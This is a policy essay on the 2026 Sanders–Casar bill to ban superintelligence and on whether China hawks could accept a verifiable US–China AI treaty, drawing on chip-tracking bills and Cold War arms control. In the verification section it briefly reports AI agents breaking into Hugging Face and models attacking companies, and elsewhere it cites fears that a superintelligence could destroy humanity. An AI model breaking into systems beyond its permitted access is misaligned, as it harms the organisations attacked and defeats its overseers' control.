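The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 begins with domestic measures. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in force. The agency would monitor the most powerful systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

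With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters. The summary's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, gives a narrower definition that requires the system to exceed people across most domains. MIRI's draft avoids much of this argument by defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build it.

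The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, along with "policies such as export controls", which are more often associated with China hawks like Jim Banks than with progressives. The summary does not mention inspections or any other check on China, although Casar has said separately that he wants the treaty to be verifiable.

A hawk's strongest complaint would be that the bill stops American developers first and sends diplomats afterwards, whereas MIRI's draft binds both countries at once. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Few arms treaties have taken so little time to negotiate.

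Some of the industry leaders whom Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes also attach a condition to slowing down. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. A pause that began when China accepted the same limits, or that ended if China still refused after a few months, would be closer to what they said.

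Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said that "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries was poised to become speaker on 3 January. But the bill's sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

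### The hawk's objection

A hawk can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still reject a treaty. He would say that Beijing keeps agreements only while they require little sacrifice. The Party controls the courts, the newspapers and ultimately the companies, so the lawsuits and reporters that would expose a secret American laboratory would not expose a Chinese one. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation would risk prison, and her relatives in China would suffer even if she got the asylum that MIRI's draft offers. Inspectors would see only what Chinese officials had prepared for them.

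American companies would mostly obey the treaty. Their research teams would scatter, their chips would age, and investors would put their money elsewhere. By the time Washington was sure that China had cheated, the American lead would be gone and hard to rebuild. A single violation could also matter far more than it does under a nuclear treaty, where a cheater gains some extra warheads, because a country that secretly builds the first superintelligence might gain control of everything.

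MIRI's researchers agree with that last point, but their reason is that they expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Beijing would have some grounds for suspicion, since the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it.

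### China's record with agreements

In technology policy, hawks most often cite the cyber agreement of September 2015. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly support anyone who did. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in successful break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye attributed it partly to reforms in the Chinese military and to American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers.

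In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to China's state security ministry. The agreement was a fair test of an unverified Chinese promise, and the result was poor. Hawks see a promise that lasted three years at most. More hopeful observers see a temporary fall in thefts, and sceptics suspect that the work moved from careless soldiers to better spies who were caught less often. The evidence cannot settle which of them is right, because the agreement included no inspections and no agreed way to prove a violation.

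China's record on ozone is more encouraging. The Montreal Protocol, which MIRI's researchers cite as a precedent, banned production of CFC-11 worldwide from 2010. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions were rising again, and the next year a team using air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were probably using the gas to make insulating foam. The government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. This shows that outsiders can detect some treaty violations without entering China. However, the violators were private firms, and Beijing gave up very little by stopping them. It would give up much more by stopping a state AI programme.

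Two other cases support the hawks' distrust of China. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms for 50 years after 1997, but it imposed a sweeping security law there in 2020. In Trump's own trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy large amounts of American exports, but it bought less than three fifths of the promised amount over the next two years. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Although the shortfall was visible in public customs data, Washington did little about it at the time, so a treaty needs a credible response to violations as much as it needs inspectors.

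Hawks also point to chip smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accused China of continuing to violate American export controls. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Beijing never agreed to the export controls, so the smuggling is weak evidence of how it treats its own promises. But smuggling does make China's chips harder to count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and nobody outside the country has a list of them.

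### How inspection lowers the need for trust

In the model of restraint and racing, a government that sees being cheated as subjugation holds back only if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above 6/7. Inspection can lower that figure without making the rival any more trustworthy. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself, and let *L* be the value of holding back while the rival races. Restraint is worth 4*p* + *L*(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when

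*p* > (2 − *L*)/(3 − *L*).

With *L* = −4, the threshold is 6/7. If inspectors discover cheating early enough for the victim to resume its own programme before it has lost much, *L* might rise to 0, which would lower the threshold to 2/3.

Inspectors will sometimes miss cheating. If they catch it early with probability *d*, and a violation they miss still has a payoff of −4, the average value of *L* is −4(1 − *d*).

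| Chance that inspectors catch cheating early | Required chance that the rival restrains |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 86 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent |
| 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 90 percent | 71 percent |
| 100 percent | 67 percent |

A government that thought its rival 75 percent likely to hold back would also hold back if inspectors caught more than three-quarters of violations. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that imperfect inspection can be worth having. It also suggests that no amount of inspection would persuade a government that considers Beijing almost certain to cheat, if inspection only limits the harm from cheating. To persuade such a government, inspection would also have to deter Beijing from cheating.

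The incentive to cheat on a treaty depends on the response to a violation. Suppose a leader expects the winner to dominate the world, and so values racing alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 4. If inspectors catch him cheating and the rival starts racing again, he gets 2. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 when *d* is more than one in three. A leader on either side who knows that his rival would respond quickly has much less reason to cheat.

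### The checks that exist and the checks that don't

The draft's timetable for complaints is measured in days, while a large hidden cluster could exceed the training limit in hours. The times below assume the same rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, and the judgments on detection come from Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | How easily others could find it |
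|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty |

This is less alarming than it looks, because the threshold is set well below the point of danger. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the scale at which Hawley's bill begins to apply, would take 10,000 hidden chips almost four months. Clusters of that size use as much electricity as a town, and their power lines show up in satellite images. Clusters of around 1,000 chips are harder to deal with, especially if several small sites could train one model together, so the draft bans research on training methods that would make this easier.

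The other checks vary widely in readiness. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) was frank about the weak ones.

| Check | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Available now, for large data centers |
| Chipmakers' sales records | Available now, but smuggled chips are missing |
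| Monitoring of chip factories | Feasible, since perhaps three factories make the main processors for most AI chips, but China's own factories would have to open too |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites and untried at data centers |
| Slow connections between groups of chips, which allow them to run models but hinder training | Early research |
| Rerunning a sample of the work a data center declares | Early research |
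| Secure meters inside the chips | Probably two to five years away |
| Checks on banned research | Mostly interviews, auditors and whistleblowers |

Detecting secret research is the hardest task, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a way to train AI with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. But tracking researchers would not reveal all their ideas, and a hawk would be right to put little faith in this part of the agreement.

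Methods for counting chips are much further along. The two governments could begin with a crude system in which inspectors count the chips in known data centers and operators switch off any cluster that nobody can monitor. It would be expensive but need no new inventions.

The draft would be harder to enforce now than when it was written. It assumed that no existing model was very dangerous in ordinary use, so inspectors only had to prevent new training. But it was written before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If existing models can attack companies or help build their successors, inspectors would also need to monitor what the models do, including what customers ask of them. Scher and colleagues warned that such controls would be more invasive, and that each year of AI progress before an agreement makes verification harder.

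### The Chip Security Act's location checks

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the annual defence package, would build part of this system for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025, and its sponsors include hawks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most popular method of verifying a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a coded proof of its identity, and the server times the reply.

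The timing check works because no signal can travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. If an exporter says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, a server there should receive its reply within a few milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 2 × 2,500 ÷ 200,000 = 0.025 seconds, or 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, he would have to extract its secret key and install it in a machine there, which a state might be able to do. Engineers have already demonstrated the timing method on the H100.

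Reports disagree about how much the bill requires. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, says the bill would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and report suspected diversions. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off. That version instead accepts some existing security practices and lets the commerce secretary waive some rules. In November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology.

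The White House had not endorsed the bill by mid-November, according to The Korea Times. But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence package because he wants more military spending.

A treaty could reuse the bill's servers and coded chip identities, the practice of reporting missing chips, and the officials who know how to interpret the results. Elizabeth Warren summarized the idea as putting a tag on every chip that leaves the country, which is close to the register that MIRI's draft requires. But a treaty would have to go further. The bill covers exported American chips, but not those in American data centers, those made by Huawei, or those already smuggled. It also tracks only a chip's location, not how the chip is used.

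Beijing already sees tracking as a threat. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were discussing the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden features that could locate them or shut them down. Chinese officials might accept the same technology if their own engineers had taken it apart, if China ran some of the servers, and if American chips were tracked too. Hawley's decoupling bill would forbid most of the joint engineering this would involve.

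Hawks have gone further than the treaty's drafters in rewarding whistleblowers. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, senators passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers protection and asylum but leaves out payments, because governments may see them as bribing citizens to betray their countries. Senators who would pay a whistleblower in Singapore for reporting smuggled chips could hardly object to paying one for reporting a secret data center.

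### Foreign inspectors in American data centers

China hawks want American inspectors inside Chinese data centers, but China would insist on sending its own inspectors to data centers in Virginia. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve an American company's training run if it used more computation than 16 chips can perform in about a week. The technical body's staff would see the company's code and training data, and the body would have to share everything it learned with both governments.

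Nationalists call this kind of treaty "globalism", meaning that it lets international bodies make a country's decisions. Bessent attacked Sanders merely for putting two Chinese professors on a panel. A treaty that gave a Chinese official a veto in an American laboratory would provoke much harsher attacks, and critics would have a point, because inspectors can be spies and American companies have the most to lose from a leak while they are ahead.

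Under the draft's safeguards, inspectors could not take away storage devices, instruments could replace people at sensitive sites, and a researcher's own government could supervise interviews. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement could be misused for authoritarian ends, since it gathers AI infrastructure in a few places and monitors researchers, but they argue that a private race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument may not reassure conservatives who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley. The ban on publishing some research would also face a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the comparable secrecy rules for nuclear weapons violate free speech.

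International inspectors already visit American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved, and a 1998 law requires private companies to comply. An AI treaty could also work without a new global agency. Scher pointed out in his talk that the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on the two governments alone. A treaty between the United States and China, approved by two thirds of the Senate, would be harder to call globalism than the technical body in MIRI's draft. Enforcement against other countries would be less orderly, though the two powers would probably dominate it anyway.

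For the populist right, the foreignness of the inspectors matters more than inspection itself. Humans First already wants the government to test and approve models before release, and its supporters would probably welcome an American inspector in every large data center. Secure meters would let American inspectors guard American sites while Beijing received only sealed readings from instruments that both sides had examined. The meters would therefore make a treaty easier to accept politically as well as easier to verify, but they are still two to five years away. Until they exist, each government has to choose between admitting the other's inspectors and trusting its word. Hawks who want a treaty on their own terms have good reason to fund the research now, and it requires no prior agreement with China.

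### Conservatives who want a treaty

A treaty has had some open support on the right. Geoffrey Miller argued for one at the National Conservatism conference. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner before Xi's visit in September 2026, reminded readers that Trump "literally wrote the book on the art of the deal" and urged him to secure a strong international agreement with Xi that would end a reckless competition and reduce the danger of losing control of AI. This argument appeals to Trump's idea of himself as a dealmaker and does not require him to trust anyone. The Examiner had also published the argument that China would never match an American slowdown, so the article is evidence of a debate among conservatives rather than a shift in their opinion.

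The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small campaign run by the activist Rufo Guerreschi, has tried to reach Trump through the people around him. It is named after the United States' proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The United States presented that plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born. The coalition has written a memo of more than 350 pages profiling people who might influence him, including JD Vance, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. Guerreschi believes that most of them are privately uneasy about the AI race, and he wants them to persuade Trump that a treaty would earn him "a legacy worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes".

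His account comes from a fundraising appeal and deserves some caution. The group was spending about $7,500 a month and based its profiles largely on published articles and videos. Bannon was on the list, but in September 2026 he called for cutting China off, not for a treaty. Guerreschi also cites polling in which 77 percent of American voters support a strong international treaty on AI, but a question that mentioned Chinese inspectors would probably get a different answer. The coalition's members include a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which has campaigned since 1947 for stronger world institutions, and a hostile *War Room* guest could easily find that out.

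Conservatives have a better argument for a treaty than the Nobel Prize. Domestic laws, including all of Hawley's rules on testing and liability, bind only Americans. Export controls slow China but cannot stop it. A hawk who fears a Chinese superintelligence above all else has to keep America ahead for as long as China is trying, or find a way to make China stop. He can prefer the second without believing anything Beijing says, provided that he can count the chips, see inside the data centers and resume American development quickly if the count is wrong. He might reasonably ask for those three things before he signs, and some are already in bills his own side wrote.

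## Cold War hawks and arms control treaties

Conservatives have signed intrusive treaties with a Communist rival before, and Bernie Sanders has asked Trump to follow the best-known example, the agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, by making a treaty with Xi on AI. "Trump and Xi must do the same," Sanders wrote on 13 September 2026, two days before the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams. The article also quoted Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore and thought a deal on AI "next to impossible" because both governments count AI among their core security interests.

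Reagan is a complicated model because he both opposed and supported arms control with Moscow. In 1979 he belonged to a committee that fought the SALT II treaty, which the Senate never voted on. In 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which let Soviet inspectors live in Utah, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5.

### How hawks fought SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with the limit falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Each side would check compliance using its own satellites, radar and listening posts, which the other promised not to interfere with. Neither could inspect the other's bases.

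Hawks had organised long before the SALT II treaty was signed. In November 1976 a group of former officials and academics founded the Committee on the Present Danger, reusing the name of a 1950 group that had campaigned for rearmament. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements, was its leading critic of the treaty. Reagan joined its board. Members testified in the Senate, debated administration officials and sent out pamphlets.

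Hawks mainly objected that SALT II left the Soviet Union with enough warheads to attack every American missile silo. The treaty let the Soviets keep 308 very large missiles with up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads. The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles in silos, so the Soviets could aim two warheads at each silo and have almost a thousand left over. Defenders of the treaty answered that American submarines and bombers would survive such an attack, and that without the treaty the Soviets could put even more warheads on each missile. Hawks also doubted that the United States could detect cheating, since it had just lost two important listening posts in the Iranian revolution.

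Carter came closer to getting the SALT II treaty ratified than people usually remember. He needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) describes his search for a senator whom others would trust. The White House failed to win over either Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat who compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, or Howard Baker, the Republican leader, who wanted to run for president in 1980. It then turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia and an expert on defence.

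Senator Sam Nunn was willing to support the SALT II treaty in return for more military spending. Carter had asked for an increase of 3 percent after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 percent. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 to 6 in November 1979, and in December Carter offered about 4 percent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to postpone the vote, and it never voted on the treaty.

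The Committee on the Present Danger was only partly responsible for SALT II's failure to win ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thought the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid or late August 1979. The discovery of a Soviet brigade that had been in Cuba since the 1960s then delayed the hearings and made American intelligence look careless. The hawks' campaign probably mattered mostly because it made the treaty vulnerable to bad news. If the treaty had had 80 votes that summer, it might have been revived after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

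During his campaign, Reagan called SALT II fatally flawed, but as president he kept to its limits until 1986, as long as the Soviets did too.

### How a hawk got the INF Treaty through

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began as a demand that many people expected Moscow to refuse. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its comparable ones. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who had worked for Jackson, pushed for this "zero option", and critics suspected that he wanted the talks to fail. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in late 1983. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted the idea in 1987.

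The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and included the inspections that SALT II had lacked. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

| Measure | Terms |
|---|---|
| Data | Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites, and updated the lists every six months |
| First inspections | Inspectors checked the lists between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect |
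| Short-notice inspections | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
| Speed | The host had nine hours to bring inspectors to a site once they had named it |
| Factory gates | Up to 30 inspectors could live outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years |
| Destruction | Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles |

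Under the INF Treaty, each country could carry out 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, so the search for hidden missiles still depended on satellites and spies. Washington had originally wanted to inspect any suspicious site. It withdrew this demand in 1987, after Moscow became more open to inspections, because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors at their own sites. Hawks who ask for unlimited inspections of Chinese data centers could face the same problem.

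Many conservatives opposed the treaty. Howard Phillips, who ran the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda, and activists bought newspaper advertisements that compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but let each side keep the warheads, and he suspected that the Soviets had hidden some missiles. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger warned that the treaty would leave Western Europe facing larger Soviet armies without the missiles that helped deter them. Most of the Republicans running to succeed Reagan also attacked the treaty, though Vice President George Bush supported it.

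These arguments changed hardly any votes. Democrats held 54 Senate seats, so ratification required at least 13 Republican votes, and it received 42. Four Republicans and one Democrat voted against it. Nitze had campaigned against SALT II, but he became one of Reagan's arms negotiators and supported the new treaty.

Reagan's reputation as a hawk was only one of the reasons the Senate approved the INF Treaty. The treaty covered perhaps one in twenty of the two countries' nuclear weapons, required the Soviets to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and had far better inspections than SALT II. A Democratic president would have had a good chance of getting the same text ratified, although he would probably have had to make more concessions to win approval.

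### What a hawk's signature tells other people

Kreps and colleagues draw that conclusion from the longer record. Republican presidents have tended to win bigger majorities for nuclear treaties with Moscow, but Democratic presidents have also won approval for theirs.

| Agreement | Signed by | Senate vote | Republican senators in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | 98 percent |
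| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | None | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan | 93–5 | 91 percent |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | 95–0 | 100 percent |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | 32 percent |

Their explanation is a mathematical model of what a president's signature reveals. Suppose a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *n*. A politician's satisfaction with the result is

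(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*).

The first part is what remains for civilian uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about that competition and is high for hawks. The politician's ideal level of spending is √(*gn*) − *n*.

In a hypothetical case, the country now spends 30 percent and its rival 20 percent, and a treaty requires the rival to cut to 5 percent.

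| Politician | Ideal spending if the rival cheats and stays at 20 percent | Ideal spending if the rival cuts to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.8) | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| Hawk (*g* = 1.8) | 40 percent | 25 percent |

The dove would like to cut spending even if the rival cheats, so his signature on a treaty is little evidence of whether the rival can be trusted. The hawk would spend more if he expected cheating, so if he signs a treaty that cuts American spending to 25 percent, he must believe that the other side will comply. A senator who has not seen the secret intelligence can infer its content from the hawk's willingness to sign.

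A dove can get round this by persuading a hawkish and well-informed senator to endorse the deal. The concessions needed to win that endorsement are the "ratification premium" of the paper's title. The endorsement is informative even though everyone knows about the concessions, because such a senator would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he submitted New START, and later raised this to $85 billion. Jon Kyl, the Republican he was courting, withdrew his support anyway, and Obama relied on Bob Corker of Tennessee instead.

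The case studies fit this account, but they compare only two pairs of treaties, and some of the difference between Republicans and Democrats comes from ordinary party politics. In the model, a senator who opposes a treaty to embarrass the president behaves the same as one who is more hawkish.

Survey experiments can separate the two more cleanly, because the researchers decide who the president is. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran a series of them and found that hawks have an advantage at home when they start to make peace with an enemy. Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, reports results from a scenario with China as the rival, in which American respondents judged a hawkish or dovish president who either kept to existing policy or made a conciliatory gesture. The gesture raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk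 by 12.

The hawk therefore also lost support, but less of it. The respondents read only a short description of an imaginary president, with no hostile committee buying advertisements against him and no rival party calling him a traitor. The experiment is good evidence of how a president's reputation affects voters who have heard nothing else, but it offers little evidence of how they would react after a month of criticism from a broadcaster such as Steve Bannon.

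### Beijing's side of the bargain

The qualities that help a hawk win support for an agreement at home can also make foreigners less willing to cooperate with him. In two surveys in 2021, each of more than 2,000 Americans, respondents read about a Russian leader who closed one of his Arctic bases. When the United States had the stronger position in the Arctic, about 30 percent wanted to close American bases in return if the Russian was a hawk, and about 46 percent if he was a dove. Respondents doubted that a hawk really wanted peace.

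When Russia had the stronger position, fewer than 20 percent of respondents wanted to respond in kind to either leader. Support reached 44 percent only when Russia closed seven of its nine bases, which left the Americans ahead. China is the weaker side in AI. If its officials think like these respondents, they would not reciprocate a small American gesture, such as delaying one model by a few months, because China would still be behind. The respondents were ordinary Americans considering military bases, so this is only weak evidence of how the Chinese government would react.

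Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the best pairing for peace is a hawk in a democracy and a dove in a dictatorship. Voters can punish a democratic leader, so he needs the hawk's credibility. A dictator faces no elections and can follow his own preferences, so it helps if he prefers cooperation. Gorbachev replaced his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 and made concessions on inspections. He also valued Reagan's reputation, because he thought a deal with Reagan would last. Mao Zedong had similarly told Nixon that he "preferred rightists".

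Goldfien tests the theory on only two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, and both are successes with the pairing he recommends. He presents the theory as probabilistic, and it has exceptions. Mao was not a dove, but he still reached an understanding with Nixon.

The history of the INF Treaty supports him on one important point. Moscow agreed to scrap its missiles only after the Americans had deployed theirs, which is the hawks' case for pressure. But the American missiles were already in Europe under Konstantin Chernenko, and there was no deal until Gorbachev replaced him. Pressure seems to have helped, but the deal also seems to have required a Soviet leader who wanted to end the competition. Few people would call Xi Jinping a dove, but his government has said it wants to cooperate on AI, and he may not need to be friendly to the United States if he fears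 that superintelligence would threaten the Party's power.

### Would Americans support a deal with China?

Campaigners cite polls on an AI treaty or a ban on superintelligence, but these polls do not mention China, so they are weak evidence of how Republicans and Democrats would judge an agreement with Xi.

In 1979, large majorities of Americans also told pollsters that they favoured an agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons. Fewer than half supported SALT II when pollsters described its terms and asked how the Senate should vote. An AI treaty would probably lose some support in the same way once people heard its terms, and Good Authority's figures suggest it would lose more under a president with a dovish reputation.

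Most voters may not follow the details of arms control treaties. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, weeks before the Senate voted on New START, in which a majority supported the treaty but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. This inattention gives a lot of influence to the few people who interpret treaties for the public.

### A new Committee on the Present Danger

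In March 2019 a group of conservatives revived the name again when they founded the Committee on the Present Danger: China. Bannon was among its first members. Its vice chairman was Frank Gaffney, who had left Reagan's Pentagon in 1987 and then criticised the INF Treaty. The committee regards the Chinese Communist Party as a threat to America's existence and holds that the two countries cannot coexist for long while the Party rules. It has opposed Chinese telecommunications companies in Western networks, American investment in Chinese firms, and the older policy of drawing China into the world economy in the hope of changing it.

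The committee's founding aims do not mention superintelligence, but they are hard to reconcile with a treaty about it. A treaty would require Washington to coexist with the Chinese Communist Party and probably to offer it something, and the committee expects no lasting coexistence. The 1976 committee at least claimed to want a better agreement with the Soviet Union than the one Carter had negotiated. It is not obvious what terms the newer committee would accept.

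People who hope that populists will do for AI what Reagan did for missiles are combining several different jobs.

| Job | In the Cold War | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the agreement | Nixon, Reagan | Trump |
| Vouch for it in the Senate | Nunn | Possibly Josh Hawley or Tom Cotton |
| Campaign about it from outside | Nitze's committee, Howard Phillips | Bannon, Amy Kremer's Humans First |

Most populists who worry about AI cannot currently conclude an agreement with China, but they can make one politically harder to reach or help defend it. Bannon already has an audience, while the first campaigners against SALT II had to build one, and his proposal to cut China off from American AI would compete with a treaty. If Trump negotiated an agreement, Bannon would have to choose between opposing it, as Phillips did in 1987, and following the president, as most Republicans did. The response of Humans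 First is harder to predict because its leaders talk more about American companies than about China.

A senator like Hawley might be more useful than Sanders. His bill to separate American and Chinese AI would make it hard to accuse him of being soft on China, so his support for inspections would be informative in a way that Sanders's is not. In the model, the senator also has to be well informed. Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee until the new Congress meets in January, would know more than Hawley about whether Washington could catch Chinese cheating. Democrats will control the Senate but fall well short of two thirds, so a treaty will need many Republican votes, as it did in 1988.

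Trump fits the role of Reagan less well than Sanders implies. People trusted Nixon's and Reagan's deals with Communists because they thought both men disliked making them. Trump is proud of making deals, has met Xi twice this year and has allowed Nvidia to sell China chips that hawks wanted to keep from it. A sceptical senator might wonder whether a deal was safe or Trump just wanted one, a concern Kyl raised about Obama and New START. Trump may therefore need hawkish endorsers almost as much as a Democrat would, though his supporters are more loyal than Carter's were.

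Those supporters may not have much choice. In 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told Kissinger that the Republican right would make trouble over the first SALT agreements but had "nowhere else to go". Populists who dislike a deal with Xi are unlikely to join the Democrats. But Trump cannot run again, and Republicans seeking the 2028 nomination will be tempted to attack the agreement, as Baker attacked SALT II and several candidates attacked the INF Treaty.

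Hawks outside government can sometimes help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that the Senate will reject a weaker treaty. Nitze's committee and its Senate allies could have helped Carter in this way. But Kreps and colleagues point out that hawkish senators cannot credibly promise to accept a treaty that meets their demands, because they can ask for more once the president has signed it. An AI safety group gains something by persuading a hawk to endorse strict inspections in advance, but it has no guarantee that he will still be satisfied when a treaty exists.

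### Why AI is harder than missiles

Companies could sell the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev scrapped only to governments. According to Kreps and colleagues, arms control attracts few interest groups, whereas trade attracts many, each of which has to be satisfied and gives Congress its own version of the facts. AI is more like trade in this respect. Nvidia fought even a bill about the order in which it could serve its customers, and a ban on training more powerful models would cost the industry far more.

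The concessions that hawks demanded in the past would also be harder to grant for an AI treaty. Nunn wanted more conventional and nuclear forces, and Kyl wanted a modernised arsenal. SALT II and New START did not forbid either, and Moscow seems not to have objected. The obvious concessions to offer a China hawk for supporting an AI treaty are tighter chip controls and more money for military AI. China would object to the first, and the second could fund the research that the treaty was meant to stop. Washington could instead offer ships, aircraft or cyber defences, which would probably do less damage to the treaty.

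Reagan could also present the INF Treaty to conservatives as a good bargain, because the Soviets destroyed a thousand more missiles under it than the Americans did. The United States would give up more than China in a halt to AI development, because it is ahead. Hawks might accept that if they thought the lead was about to disappear, or that the technology would destroy whichever country had it, but that case is much harder to make in public.

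Cheating on the INF Treaty would have given the Soviets only a small advantage, because both countries still had thousands of warheads. An AI treaty would have no comparable safeguard, so it would need better inspections than the INF Treaty had. But the methods for inspecting AI are less developed than those for counting missiles were in 1987.
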